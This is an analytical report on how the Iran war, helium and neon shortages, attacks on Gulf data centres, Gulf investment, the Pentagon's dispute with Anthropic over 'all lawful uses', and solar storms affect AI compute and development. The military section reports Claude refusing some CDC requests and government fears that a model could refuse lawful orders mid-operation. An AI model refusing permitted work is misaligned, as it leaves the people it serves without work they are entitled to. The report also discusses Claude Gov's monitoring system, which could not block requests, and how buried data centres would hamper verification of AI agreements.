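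Cancelled projects might not reduce the world's compute by much. If demand for AI keeps pushing up the price of renting chips, some projects will become profitable again despite the cost of power. Nvidia could also cut its prices or sell the chips to American data centres instead. But American sites with a grid connection are scarce, so sending all the chips there would cause some delay.

An energy shock like this therefore probably concentrates AI development more than it slows it. It favours the United States, which already had most of the compute, over Europe and Asia, and cloud companies with large profits over newer ones that borrow heavily. It is hard to tell how far this has happened in 2026, because total spending figures don't show which projects companies quietly moved or dropped.

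### Helium

Some natural gas fields contain helium, which producers separate out when they process the gas. Qatar does this at its LNG plants, so when LNG exports stopped, helium exports stopped too. Iranian strikes on the plants disrupted the supply further.

Chipmakers use helium mainly to control temperature. In an etching machine, a wafer lies on a cooled plate in a near-vacuum while hot, electrically charged gas cuts patterns into its surface. A vacuum carries almost no heat away, so the machine feeds a thin layer of helium between the wafer and the plate. Helium conducts heat very well, though slightly less well than hydrogen, and unlike hydrogen it doesn't burn or react with anything.

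Taiwan was vulnerable to the shortage because its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Large stockpiles of helium are hard to keep because it is shipped as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils away, and a shipping container holds it for only about six weeks. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough to last through June. The United States once kept a national reserve underground in Texas, but it finished selling the system to a private company in 2024.

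Chipmakers could nevertheless expect to get the helium they needed. One estimate puts their share of the world's helium use at 24%, so the 70% of supply left after the 30% loss was nearly three times what they needed. If chipmakers kept all of their usual supply and nobody produced more, the supply for everyone else would fall from 76% of the old total to 46%, a cut of about 40%. The other users include hospitals with MRI scanners, makers of optical fibre, research laboratories and sellers of party balloons. Some of them can also pay a lot, but few lose as much money as a chip factory does when helium runs out.

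Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (23 April 2026) reached the same conclusion as Epoch AI. The firm expected chipmakers to outbid other industries easily, and noted that the leading ones also had reserves and recycling equipment. More pessimistic forecasters expected factories to be rationing helium by the summer.

By July the United States had replaced Qatar as the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by more than 30% that month, as Chiang (2026) reported in *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*. That increase matters little to chipmakers because helium is a tiny part of their total costs.

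About 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing in early November. A chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. But Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. Early in the war, the memory maker SK Hynix had said there was almost no chance the shortage would affect it. Polar's experience is weak evidence because it is only one company, but it fits the expectation that a shortage would affect small chipmakers before the makers of AI chips.

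There is less evidence about which users went without helium. In the 2022 shortage, suppliers rationed helium and some university physics laboratories had to shut down instruments. Research laboratories are probably going short again, since they use a lot of helium and can't raise prices to cover its higher cost.

Outbidding other buyers for helium works only while governments allow exports. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April. China followed with a temporary ban on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took as a sign that Beijing did not expect the disruption to end soon. In October the United States added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). The listing makes more federal finance available to producers and does not restrict exports. But Asian chipmakers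 now depend on the United States for much of the helium they used to get from Qatar, and the US government has already used its control over AI chips as diplomatic leverage.

### The neon scare of 2022

The chip industry had been through something similar four years earlier. The lasers that print most of the layers on a chip contain a gas mixture that is mostly neon. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made about half of the world's supply of neon pure enough for these lasers. Both stopped production within weeks. Prices soared, and many commentators predicted that the chip shortage left over from the pandemic would get worse.

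No major chipmaker had to stop production for lack of neon, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a third that year. Preparation mattered more than outbidding other industries, which can't have been the main reason because the chip industry is itself the main buyer of high-purity neon. Neon prices had shot up after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and chipmakers had responded by building up stocks, finding other suppliers and adjusting their lasers to use less gas. Chinese and South Korean producers could also expand fairly quickly, because large steelworks already separate air to obtain oxygen and, with extra equipment, can collect the neon in it as well.

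New helium supply takes longer to develop because it requires a gas field that contains helium. The chip industry got through the helium shortage for a different reason, as it uses only about a quarter of the world's supply. The two episodes are therefore weaker evidence of general resilience than they look. Companies also seem to have drawn a narrow lesson from the neon shortage. While Taiwanese chipmakers were reducing their dependence on Ukrainian neon, they almost doubled the share of rare gases they bought from Qatar.

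### Chip output by late 2026

TSMC's results are the best test of the forecasts, because a serious shortage of power or helium in Taiwan would show up there first. Revenue rose 41.2% from a year earlier to $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which included the summer months when pessimists had expected rationing. That beat the company's July forecast of at most $45.8 billion, made more than four months into the war. TSMC expected revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

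TSMC's gross margin fell from the previous quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the drop to rising shipments of chips made with the company's newest manufacturing process. New processes usually have lower margins at first, so the drop can be explained without gas or helium prices.

Higher prices can raise revenue without higher output, but counts of AI chips also show growth. Juniewicz and You estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter kept growing at about 2.5-fold a year through mid-2026. Memory was already scarce and expensive before the war and stayed that way, so high memory prices in 2026 are poor evidence of a helium problem.

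The war may still have reduced chip output. Demand was growing so fast that a shortfall of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed outside the companies. But Epoch AI and Oxford Economics were right that there would be no serious interruption, even though gas prices rose much further after Epoch AI made its forecast.

### Cheap inputs and the factories that use them

Chipmakers can withstand shortages of gas and helium because both are cheap compared with the chips they help to make, and most of the world's supply goes to other users. When some of that supply disappears, chipmakers can pay several times the old price and still make a profit, while other users go without. Their ability to outbid other users for these two inputs does not show that AI chip production could survive almost any war.

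Outbidding other buyers would do little to get AI companies more advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, because they already buy nearly all of both. It would also not be enough if a war over Taiwan closed most of the leading-edge fabs at once, because replacing the lost capacity would mean building and equipping new plants, which takes years.

Helium is a cheap input, but Oxford Economics warned that a single missing material could halt an entire production line. If chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium, as estimated, they could in principle get all they need until about three-quarters of the supply was gone. In practice they would run short much sooner, because containers would be in the wrong places and governments would keep supplies at home. The Iran war removed less than half of that three-quarters and left the Pacific open to shipping.

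### Data centres as targets

On 1 March Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf. Attacks that month damaged two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran also attacked Oracle facilities. None of these were large AI sites, so the strikes had little direct effect on frontier AI.

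They did expose a weakness in how cloud companies protect themselves. A company normally spreads its services across several buildings in a region, far enough apart that a fire or flood is unlikely to affect more than one. This works when failures are independent, but an enemy who knows the addresses can hit several buildings on the same day. Data centres are also hard to conceal or defend, because they are large and much of their cooling and electrical equipment is outdoors or on the roof.

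In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt data centre under construction for OpenAI. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus that would be several times larger than any AI data centre now operating. The original plan put the whole campus on one 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. In September six people told Reuters that the government was changing the design. The first phase will go ahead at the original site, with some added protection, but the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment,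 blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. They may put some buildings underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

Dispersing a campus limits what one attack can destroy, but the operator has to supply power, cooling, staff and air defences at every site. It also makes training harder, because the chips constantly exchange results and long distances slow this down. The problem is manageable, since Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. Serving customers is easier to divide because each request needs only a small group of chips. A dispersed campus would therefore still be useful to OpenAI, though probably more expensive than the original. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost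 or how long they would delay the project.

The war has had little effect on the world's compute so far. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, due to start operating in 2026, amount to less than 1% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the total, since the region accounts for only about 2% of the world economy. The UAE also has higher electricity costs than the United States and a small local workforce, according to Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

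The redesign could matter more for oversight. Large AI data centres are currently easy to find, and researchers estimate their capacity from satellite images of their cooling equipment and power connections. Any international agreement to limit or monitor AI training would probably rely on such methods to detect cheating. Data centres inside mountains would be much harder to count, and a government that had hidden them from Iranian missiles and drones would be reluctant to tell inspectors where they were. If other countries copy the UAE's design, AI development could become harder to verify.

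### Gulf money

Companies plan data centres in the Gulf partly because of its investors. The government investment funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and the region's AI investments total up to $300 billion, according to press reports. Some deals combine data centres in the Gulf with Gulf investment abroad. For example, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips for its own data centre campus.

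The leading laboratories value this money highly. In a memo leaked in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East could supply $100 billion or more. He wanted Anthropic to seek some of it despite his misgivings about enriching dictators. That September, Qatar's state fund joined a large Anthropic funding round.

Epoch AI rated the risk to Gulf capital as high, above the risk to any other part of the AI supply chain. Gulf investment funds get their money mainly from oil and gas profits, which the closure of the strait reduced. After missile strikes nearby, investors may also prefer safer assets, or their governments may need the money for repairs and air defence. Fund managers who strongly believed in AI could sell other assets to keep investing in it, but they would be taking a larger risk with less income.

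The loss of income is uneven. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some oil through pipelines that bypass the strait, and oil sold for more than $100 a barrel during much of September and October, which made up for part of the lost volume. Qatar relies more on gas. A pipeline to Oman carries gas past the strait, but its capacity is only about a fifth of the Gulf's LNG exports, according to Epoch AI. In March, Saudi Arabia and the UAE both said they did not intend to change their investment strategies. Such statements are easy to make, but the two countries were better able than their neighbours to keep their word.

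Gulf investment in AI runs at tens of billions of dollars a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, based on the company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Not all of that is for AI, but most of the growth is. If the Gulf supplied $50 billion a year, that would equal about 7% of the four companies' planned spending. The companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so their planned increase for 2026 was several times the whole Gulf contribution.

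The laboratories are more exposed than these companies because they depend on outside investors to cover their costs, but by late 2026 they had other sources of money. On 19 November, in the ninth month of the war, Anthropic sold shares to the public for about $81 billion, close to the sum Amodei had hoped to find in the Gulf. The Associated Press called it the largest such sale on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026).

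A withdrawal by Gulf investors would have hurt the AI industry more if stock markets had been falling. The war raised energy prices in much of the world but didn't end the AI boom, so other investors could have replaced those from the Gulf. A wider conflict that also frightened American investors would have put far more of the industry's funding at risk than the Gulf supplied.

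## Military demand and government pressure on AI laboratories

The Iran war did little damage to the supply of AI chips, but wars also affect AI through governments. An army at war may pay for better AI, which would speed up AI development, and may object to safety limits that restrict how it uses AI. The best evidence on whether war advances frontier AI comes from Ukraine, while a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic is the best evidence on military objections to safety limits.

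### Small models over Ukraine

Ukrainian attack drones use AI mainly to steer themselves over the last few hundred metres. A pilot normally flies by watching video from the drone's camera, and jamming tends to cut the radio link just as the drone drops towards its target. If the drone has a guidance module, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The module then finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

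The Ukrainian military uses AI to search video for targets. In 2024 the defence ministry said its Avengers software was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in footage from drones and fixed cameras.

Both jobs need only small models. YOLOv8, a widely used family of open models that find objects in images, ranges from 3 million to 68 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. By a rough calculation, training the largest YOLOv8 on its standard set of 118,000 photographs takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, around one six-thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A guidance module also has to run on a few watts and be cheap enough to use only once. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 modules for Ukraine from the company Auterion for about $50 million, or $1,500 each.

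This demand has little effect on frontier AI. The modules don't use high-bandwidth memory, so they don't compete with data centres for it. The war had produced about two million hours of combat video by the end of 2024, but this footage is of little use for training a model to write software. Even on the battlefield, AI competes with simpler solutions. Bondar estimated that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. Many units now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and needs no AI.

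Frontier models have military uses, mostly in desk work. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, mentions intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven targeting software, was helping to identify and rank targets. If so, frontier models were more directly involved in the fighting in Iran than in Ukraine. But the model used in Iran was an adapted version of one that Anthropic had developed mainly for other customers.

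Military budgets for AI and autonomous systems are also small beside commercial ones. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other vehicles. That is less than 2% of the roughly $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for it, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each award was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's was to last two years, and its full value would have paid for less than two days of the company's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

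The United States government could outspend the technology companies, since its total defence budget is about $1 trillion a year, but so far it hasn't tried. It influences the laboratories much more through its rules and legal powers than through its purchases.

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

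In autumn 2025 the Defense Department wanted to add Anthropic's Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

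Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

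The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic still estimated its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, it said, Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, given the harm a mistake would do. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law had fallen behind the technology. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records from data brokers, and AI could turn them into profiles of everyone in a city. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit surveillance that is lawful only because it was impossible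 when Congress wrote the rules.

The department's best argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and because a commander can't run an operation around each supplier's private rules. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department phone it in real time to request exceptions. That would be a poor arrangement in combat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

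The department also worried about the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and the customer can't directly inspect the result of that training. Claude had refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control. The government feared that Claude could also refuse a request in the middle of an operation, perhaps because Anthropic had arranged it.

Much of this fear proved unfounded during the lawsuit. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Once the department has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic can't see the requests, change the model or switch it off. The department tests each new version before using it. Michael had also complained that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's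 president, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The remaining worry is that a model may behave unexpectedly in a situation nobody tested. This is reasonable, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. The department therefore has a good reason to be careful with all AI models, and the contract dispute gives it a good reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. Neither is a good reason to make a defence contractor stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's behaviour also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract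 and wrote that "we are very close here".

### What the rivals accepted

Anthropic was the only model-maker to reject the department's standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It said its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safety controls running. Amodei called these controls "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI tightened the contract's wording on surveillance a few days later, after public criticism.

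Outsiders cannot easily judge how much OpenAI gave up, because a limit that repeats existing law adds little to a clause allowing all lawful uses. According to contract records described by Biddle (2026) in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

The department soon had alternatives. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, the department expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A single laboratory's refusal therefore delayed the department by months at most, and would have had more effect if the others had also refused.

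### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, which had to challenge each action in a different court. Section 3252 of the US military code lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage them. Section 4713 of the public contracts code, from a 2018 act, is worded more broadly, covering sabotage or other manipulation by "any person".

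Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. She threw out the designation made under that section and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. He also accepted that restrictions built into Claude could make it fail when the military needed it. Judge Karen Henderson, who had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, dissented.

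The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, but the judges also read the same events differently. Lin saw the contract dispute as a pretext, while Katsas saw it as the whole reason. Lin's reading seems stronger for the sweeping measures, since a refused contract term can't justify a ban on unrelated business. Katsas's reasoning is stronger for the narrower exclusion that was before him.

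The appeals ruling could affect laboratories other than Anthropic. CCIA, a technology industry association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk. Every leading laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training can make a model count as a security risk, a laboratory that wants government work has a reason to do less of it.

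On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Until then, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

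### How much the Iran war explains

Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war does not appear to have caused the measures, because the department had made its demand in the autumn and Hegseth had made it general policy by early January.

Preparations for the war with Iran may have made the department less patient, but it did not cite them in court. Banning Claude just before the war was also an odd way to prepare for it. Former Trump adviser Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *Anthropic and the Department of War*, said Anthropic was then the only AI company whose models worked on classified networks. The six-month phase-out let the military keep using Claude against Iran while it called Anthropic a danger.

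The war's clearest effect was on the courts. On 8 April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a fairly limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The exclusion stayed in force for the five and a half months before the ruling, long enough for the department to start replacing Claude, so even a win would have come after others had taken the company's place. The same court then upheld the exclusion, so the war may have changed the timing more than the result.

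### What a government could compel

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and Congress has to keep renewing most of it. Its main tool is the priority order. When the government or a contractor working for it marks an order as "rated", the supplier must accept it and fill it ahead of ordinary orders. The act protects the supplier from claims by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Wilfully refusing can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

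The act also lets the government decide how suppliers allocate scarce goods or services. Presidents hardly used this power between the end of the Cold War and April 2020, when the government restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment. To control the general civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet defence needs any other way.

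Both tools suit compute well. A rated order to a cloud company for a block of AI chips would be a fairly ordinary use of the act, and any laboratory renting those chips would have to wait. The government could also order Nvidia to fill its orders first, but it couldn't do the same to TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because the act doesn't apply to foreign manufacturers.

The government's power to order access to a model is more contested. Under the regulations, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms. The government could reply that a supplier can't use its terms to decide what the military does with a product. No court has settled this. An order to train a new model without safeguards would be harder for the government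 to defend, because the laboratory doesn't sell such a product and might claim that its training choices are protected speech.

The department already had Claude Gov, and only its contract with Anthropic limited the model's use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government might therefore not have needed a new model, and an order would mainly have had to override the contract. Hegseth never issued such an order.

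A supply-chain exclusion takes business away from a company but can't compel it to act, so its force depends on how much business the company stands to lose. Such exclusions are meant to be narrow. Lawfare points out that a government-wide exclusion under the 2018 act would have required separate orders from the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence, after 30 days' notice to Anthropic. Trump's announcement on social media followed none of these steps, yet agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. In an emergency, a government may get much of what it wants before anyone tests its legal authority.

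The Defense Production Act can also support oversight. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How the laboratories' own rules changed

The laboratories had begun relaxing their rules on military use two years before the Iran war.

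| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes its general ban on "military and warfare" uses, but keeps a ban on developing weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Lets US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, despite a general ban on military use |
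| February 2025 | Google | Drops a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Allows offensive cyber operations on the Defense Department's platforms |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Accepts "all lawful purposes" for classified work, with stated exceptions |

None of these changes followed an outbreak of war that involved American troops. In 2025 Google said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. Government customers were also becoming more valuable. The war in Ukraine probably helped by making defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley. Google chose not to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff objected, but it met far less opposition when it dropped its promise seven years later.

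Published rules are also becoming a poorer guide to how the military may use AI, because the limits are increasingly set in contracts that the public can't read or in special policies for government customers. The bans at the centre of the Anthropic dispute became widely known only because of that dispute.

### Whether defence work lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China has weakened the standards for judging AI. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to develop formal risk analysis during the Cold War, proposed that nuclear power should kill no more than about 100 people per million a year, roughly the level of risk that people accept in daily life. Engineers could then test a design against that limit. AI has no such limit, and Khlaaf and West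 say that companies instead use their own tests and "safety cases", which borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering without its rigour.

Their history suggests that rivalry doesn't have to lower standards, since Starr's limits came out of a much more dangerous arms race. They object to companies now setting the standard for themselves. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it.

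The Anthropic dispute only partly fits this argument. The company wanted stricter limits, which the elected government wanted to remove. By Starr's principle, the final decision was not Anthropic's to make. But Anthropic's statement that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons is the kind of measurement he wanted experts to supply, and the government responded by blacklisting the company. Congress could have debated the matter in public but had no part in the decision.

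The opposite view is that armed forces are unusually demanding customers, because their own people die when equipment fails. Claude's history gives this some support. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude evaluate each new version without Anthropic's supervision. Few commercial customers do anything similar, and these evaluations could expose faults that other users would miss.

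But much of this scrutiny concerns security and performance. Claude Gov had weaker protection against misuse than the commercial version. Its monitoring system scored each request for risk but couldn't block any, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. This arrangement leaves the military as the only check on its own use of the model, although there are good reasons to keep classified requests from a supplier.

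The department also has fewer people who can tell whether a system works, which makes it harder for it to be a demanding customer. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent office for operational testing by about half. He did this months before the quarrel with Anthropic, and no war prompted the cut.

A military commander would consider a model unreliable if it refused a lawful order, even if the refusal would have prevented a disaster. Defence demand should improve accuracy, security and resistance to enemy tampering, but it gives laboratories much less reason to work on whether a model should ever refuse. If laboratories use the same training methods for military and civilian models, the civilian models could also become more obedient.

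## A severe solar storm: power grids, transformers and data centres

A severe solar storm can black out the grids that most large data centres depend on, so it would mainly threaten the use of chips already installed, unlike a pandemic or a distant war.

### From the Sun to the transformer

A severe solar storm starts with a coronal mass ejection, in which the Sun throws out a huge cloud of electrically charged gas with a magnetic field inside it. The cloud takes between 14 and 96 hours to reach Earth, according to the *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* from NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for North America's power grids.

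If the cloud's magnetic field points south, it connects with Earth's field and lets in large amounts of energy. Currents of millions of amperes then flow through the upper atmosphere, mostly at high latitudes. As these currents vary, they change the magnetic field at the ground, and this change produces an electric field in the rock below.

This electric field may be only a few volts per kilometre, but the voltage adds up along a power line. A field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line gives 1,000 volts. If the line, the transformers at its ends and their connections to the ground have a total resistance of 5 ohms, a current of 200 amperes flows, or about 67 amperes in each of the line's three phases. Engineers call this a geomagnetically induced current.

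Rock that conducts electricity poorly produces a stronger electric field during a solar storm. The effect is large enough that Virginia has both the site with the highest expected once-a-century field in a survey of the American Northeast and the site with the lowest (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026, *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*).

Normal grid current reverses direction 120 times a second in North America, while the induced current changes over seconds or minutes. A transformer relies on a magnetic field that swings back and forth in an iron core. The nearly steady induced current pushes that field to one side, so the iron reaches its magnetic limit during half of every cycle, an effect called half-cycle saturation. The field then leaks out of the core and heats nearby metal, and the transformer draws current in sharp pulses.

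The heat can ruin a transformer, and the pulses can bring down a grid even if no equipment is damaged. The pulses raise the demand for reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and magnetic equipment and keeps the voltage up. They also contain harmonics, currents at multiples of the normal frequency, which can trip the safety switches on the equipment that supplies reactive power. If that equipment disconnects when demand for reactive power is highest, the voltage collapses.

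### What past storms did

The Dst index measures how much a storm weakens Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas. A more negative number means a stronger storm.

| Storm | Lowest Dst | Effects on wires and grids |
|---|---|---|
| September 1859 (Carrington event) | about −900, a modern estimate | Telegraph lines spark and fail on several continents |
| March 1989 | −589 | Quebec loses power for nine hours |
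| October 2003 | −383 | 50,000 Swedish customers lose power for under an hour; South Africa retires twelve damaged transformers |
| May 2024 | about −410 | The North American grid keeps serving all its customers |

During a solar storm in 1989, Quebec's grid collapsed in about ninety seconds. Harmonics tripped seven devices that supplied reactive power, the lines from the northern dams disconnected, and more than six million people lost electricity. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) puts the repair bill at $13.2 million. *Solar Storm Risk to the North American Electric Grid* (Lloyd's, 2013) puts the economic cost at C$13.2 billion. The matching digits suggest that someone mistakenly changed "million" to "billion".

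*Superstorm and GIC in May 2024* (Chen, 2026) reports that at least five ejections left the Sun on 8 and 9 May 2024 at about 1,000 kilometres a second. They reached Earth on 10 May. *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) records that induced currents exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions, but that NERC received only five reports of equipment trouble. One report concerned a generator in the Northeast whose operators reduced its output.

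The 2003 storm did more damage than the 2024 storm, which was slightly stronger on the Dst index. Better procedures may explain part of the difference, but Dst is also a poor guide to damage. The engineer John Kappenman, who has long warned about solar storms, argues that such indices miss sudden bursts that can be ten times as intense as people had thought.

### Burnt-out transformers or a tripped grid

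Lloyd's estimated that a storm like the one in 1859 would leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. Its researchers simulated the current through each large transformer, calculated how hot the windings would get and treated the hottest transformers as likely to fail. Replacing them would take months. Lloyd's warned that even 10 or 20 failed transformers could cause a long blackout if they all served the same densely populated area.

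A year earlier, NERC had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It expected the voltage to collapse and engineers to restore power within hours or days. It thought only transformers of certain older designs, or near the end of their lives, were likely to be damaged, and that the grid could usually run without a few of them.

Lloyd's and NERC disagree mainly about whether the grid's voltage would collapse before its transformers overheat. Lloyd's left voltage collapse out of its model, but a transformer needs the grid's alternating current as well as the induced current to saturate, so it mostly stops overheating once the grid is down. A fast collapse would therefore save many of the transformers that Lloyd's counts as lost. Quebec fits NERC's account, since its grid went down in ninety seconds and windings usually take minutes to overheat. Lloyd's can point to South Africa in 2003 and to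 New Jersey in 1989, where the grid stayed up and the storm ruined a transformer at a nuclear plant. A grid that stays up through the first few minutes may thus suffer more lasting damage than one that fails at once.

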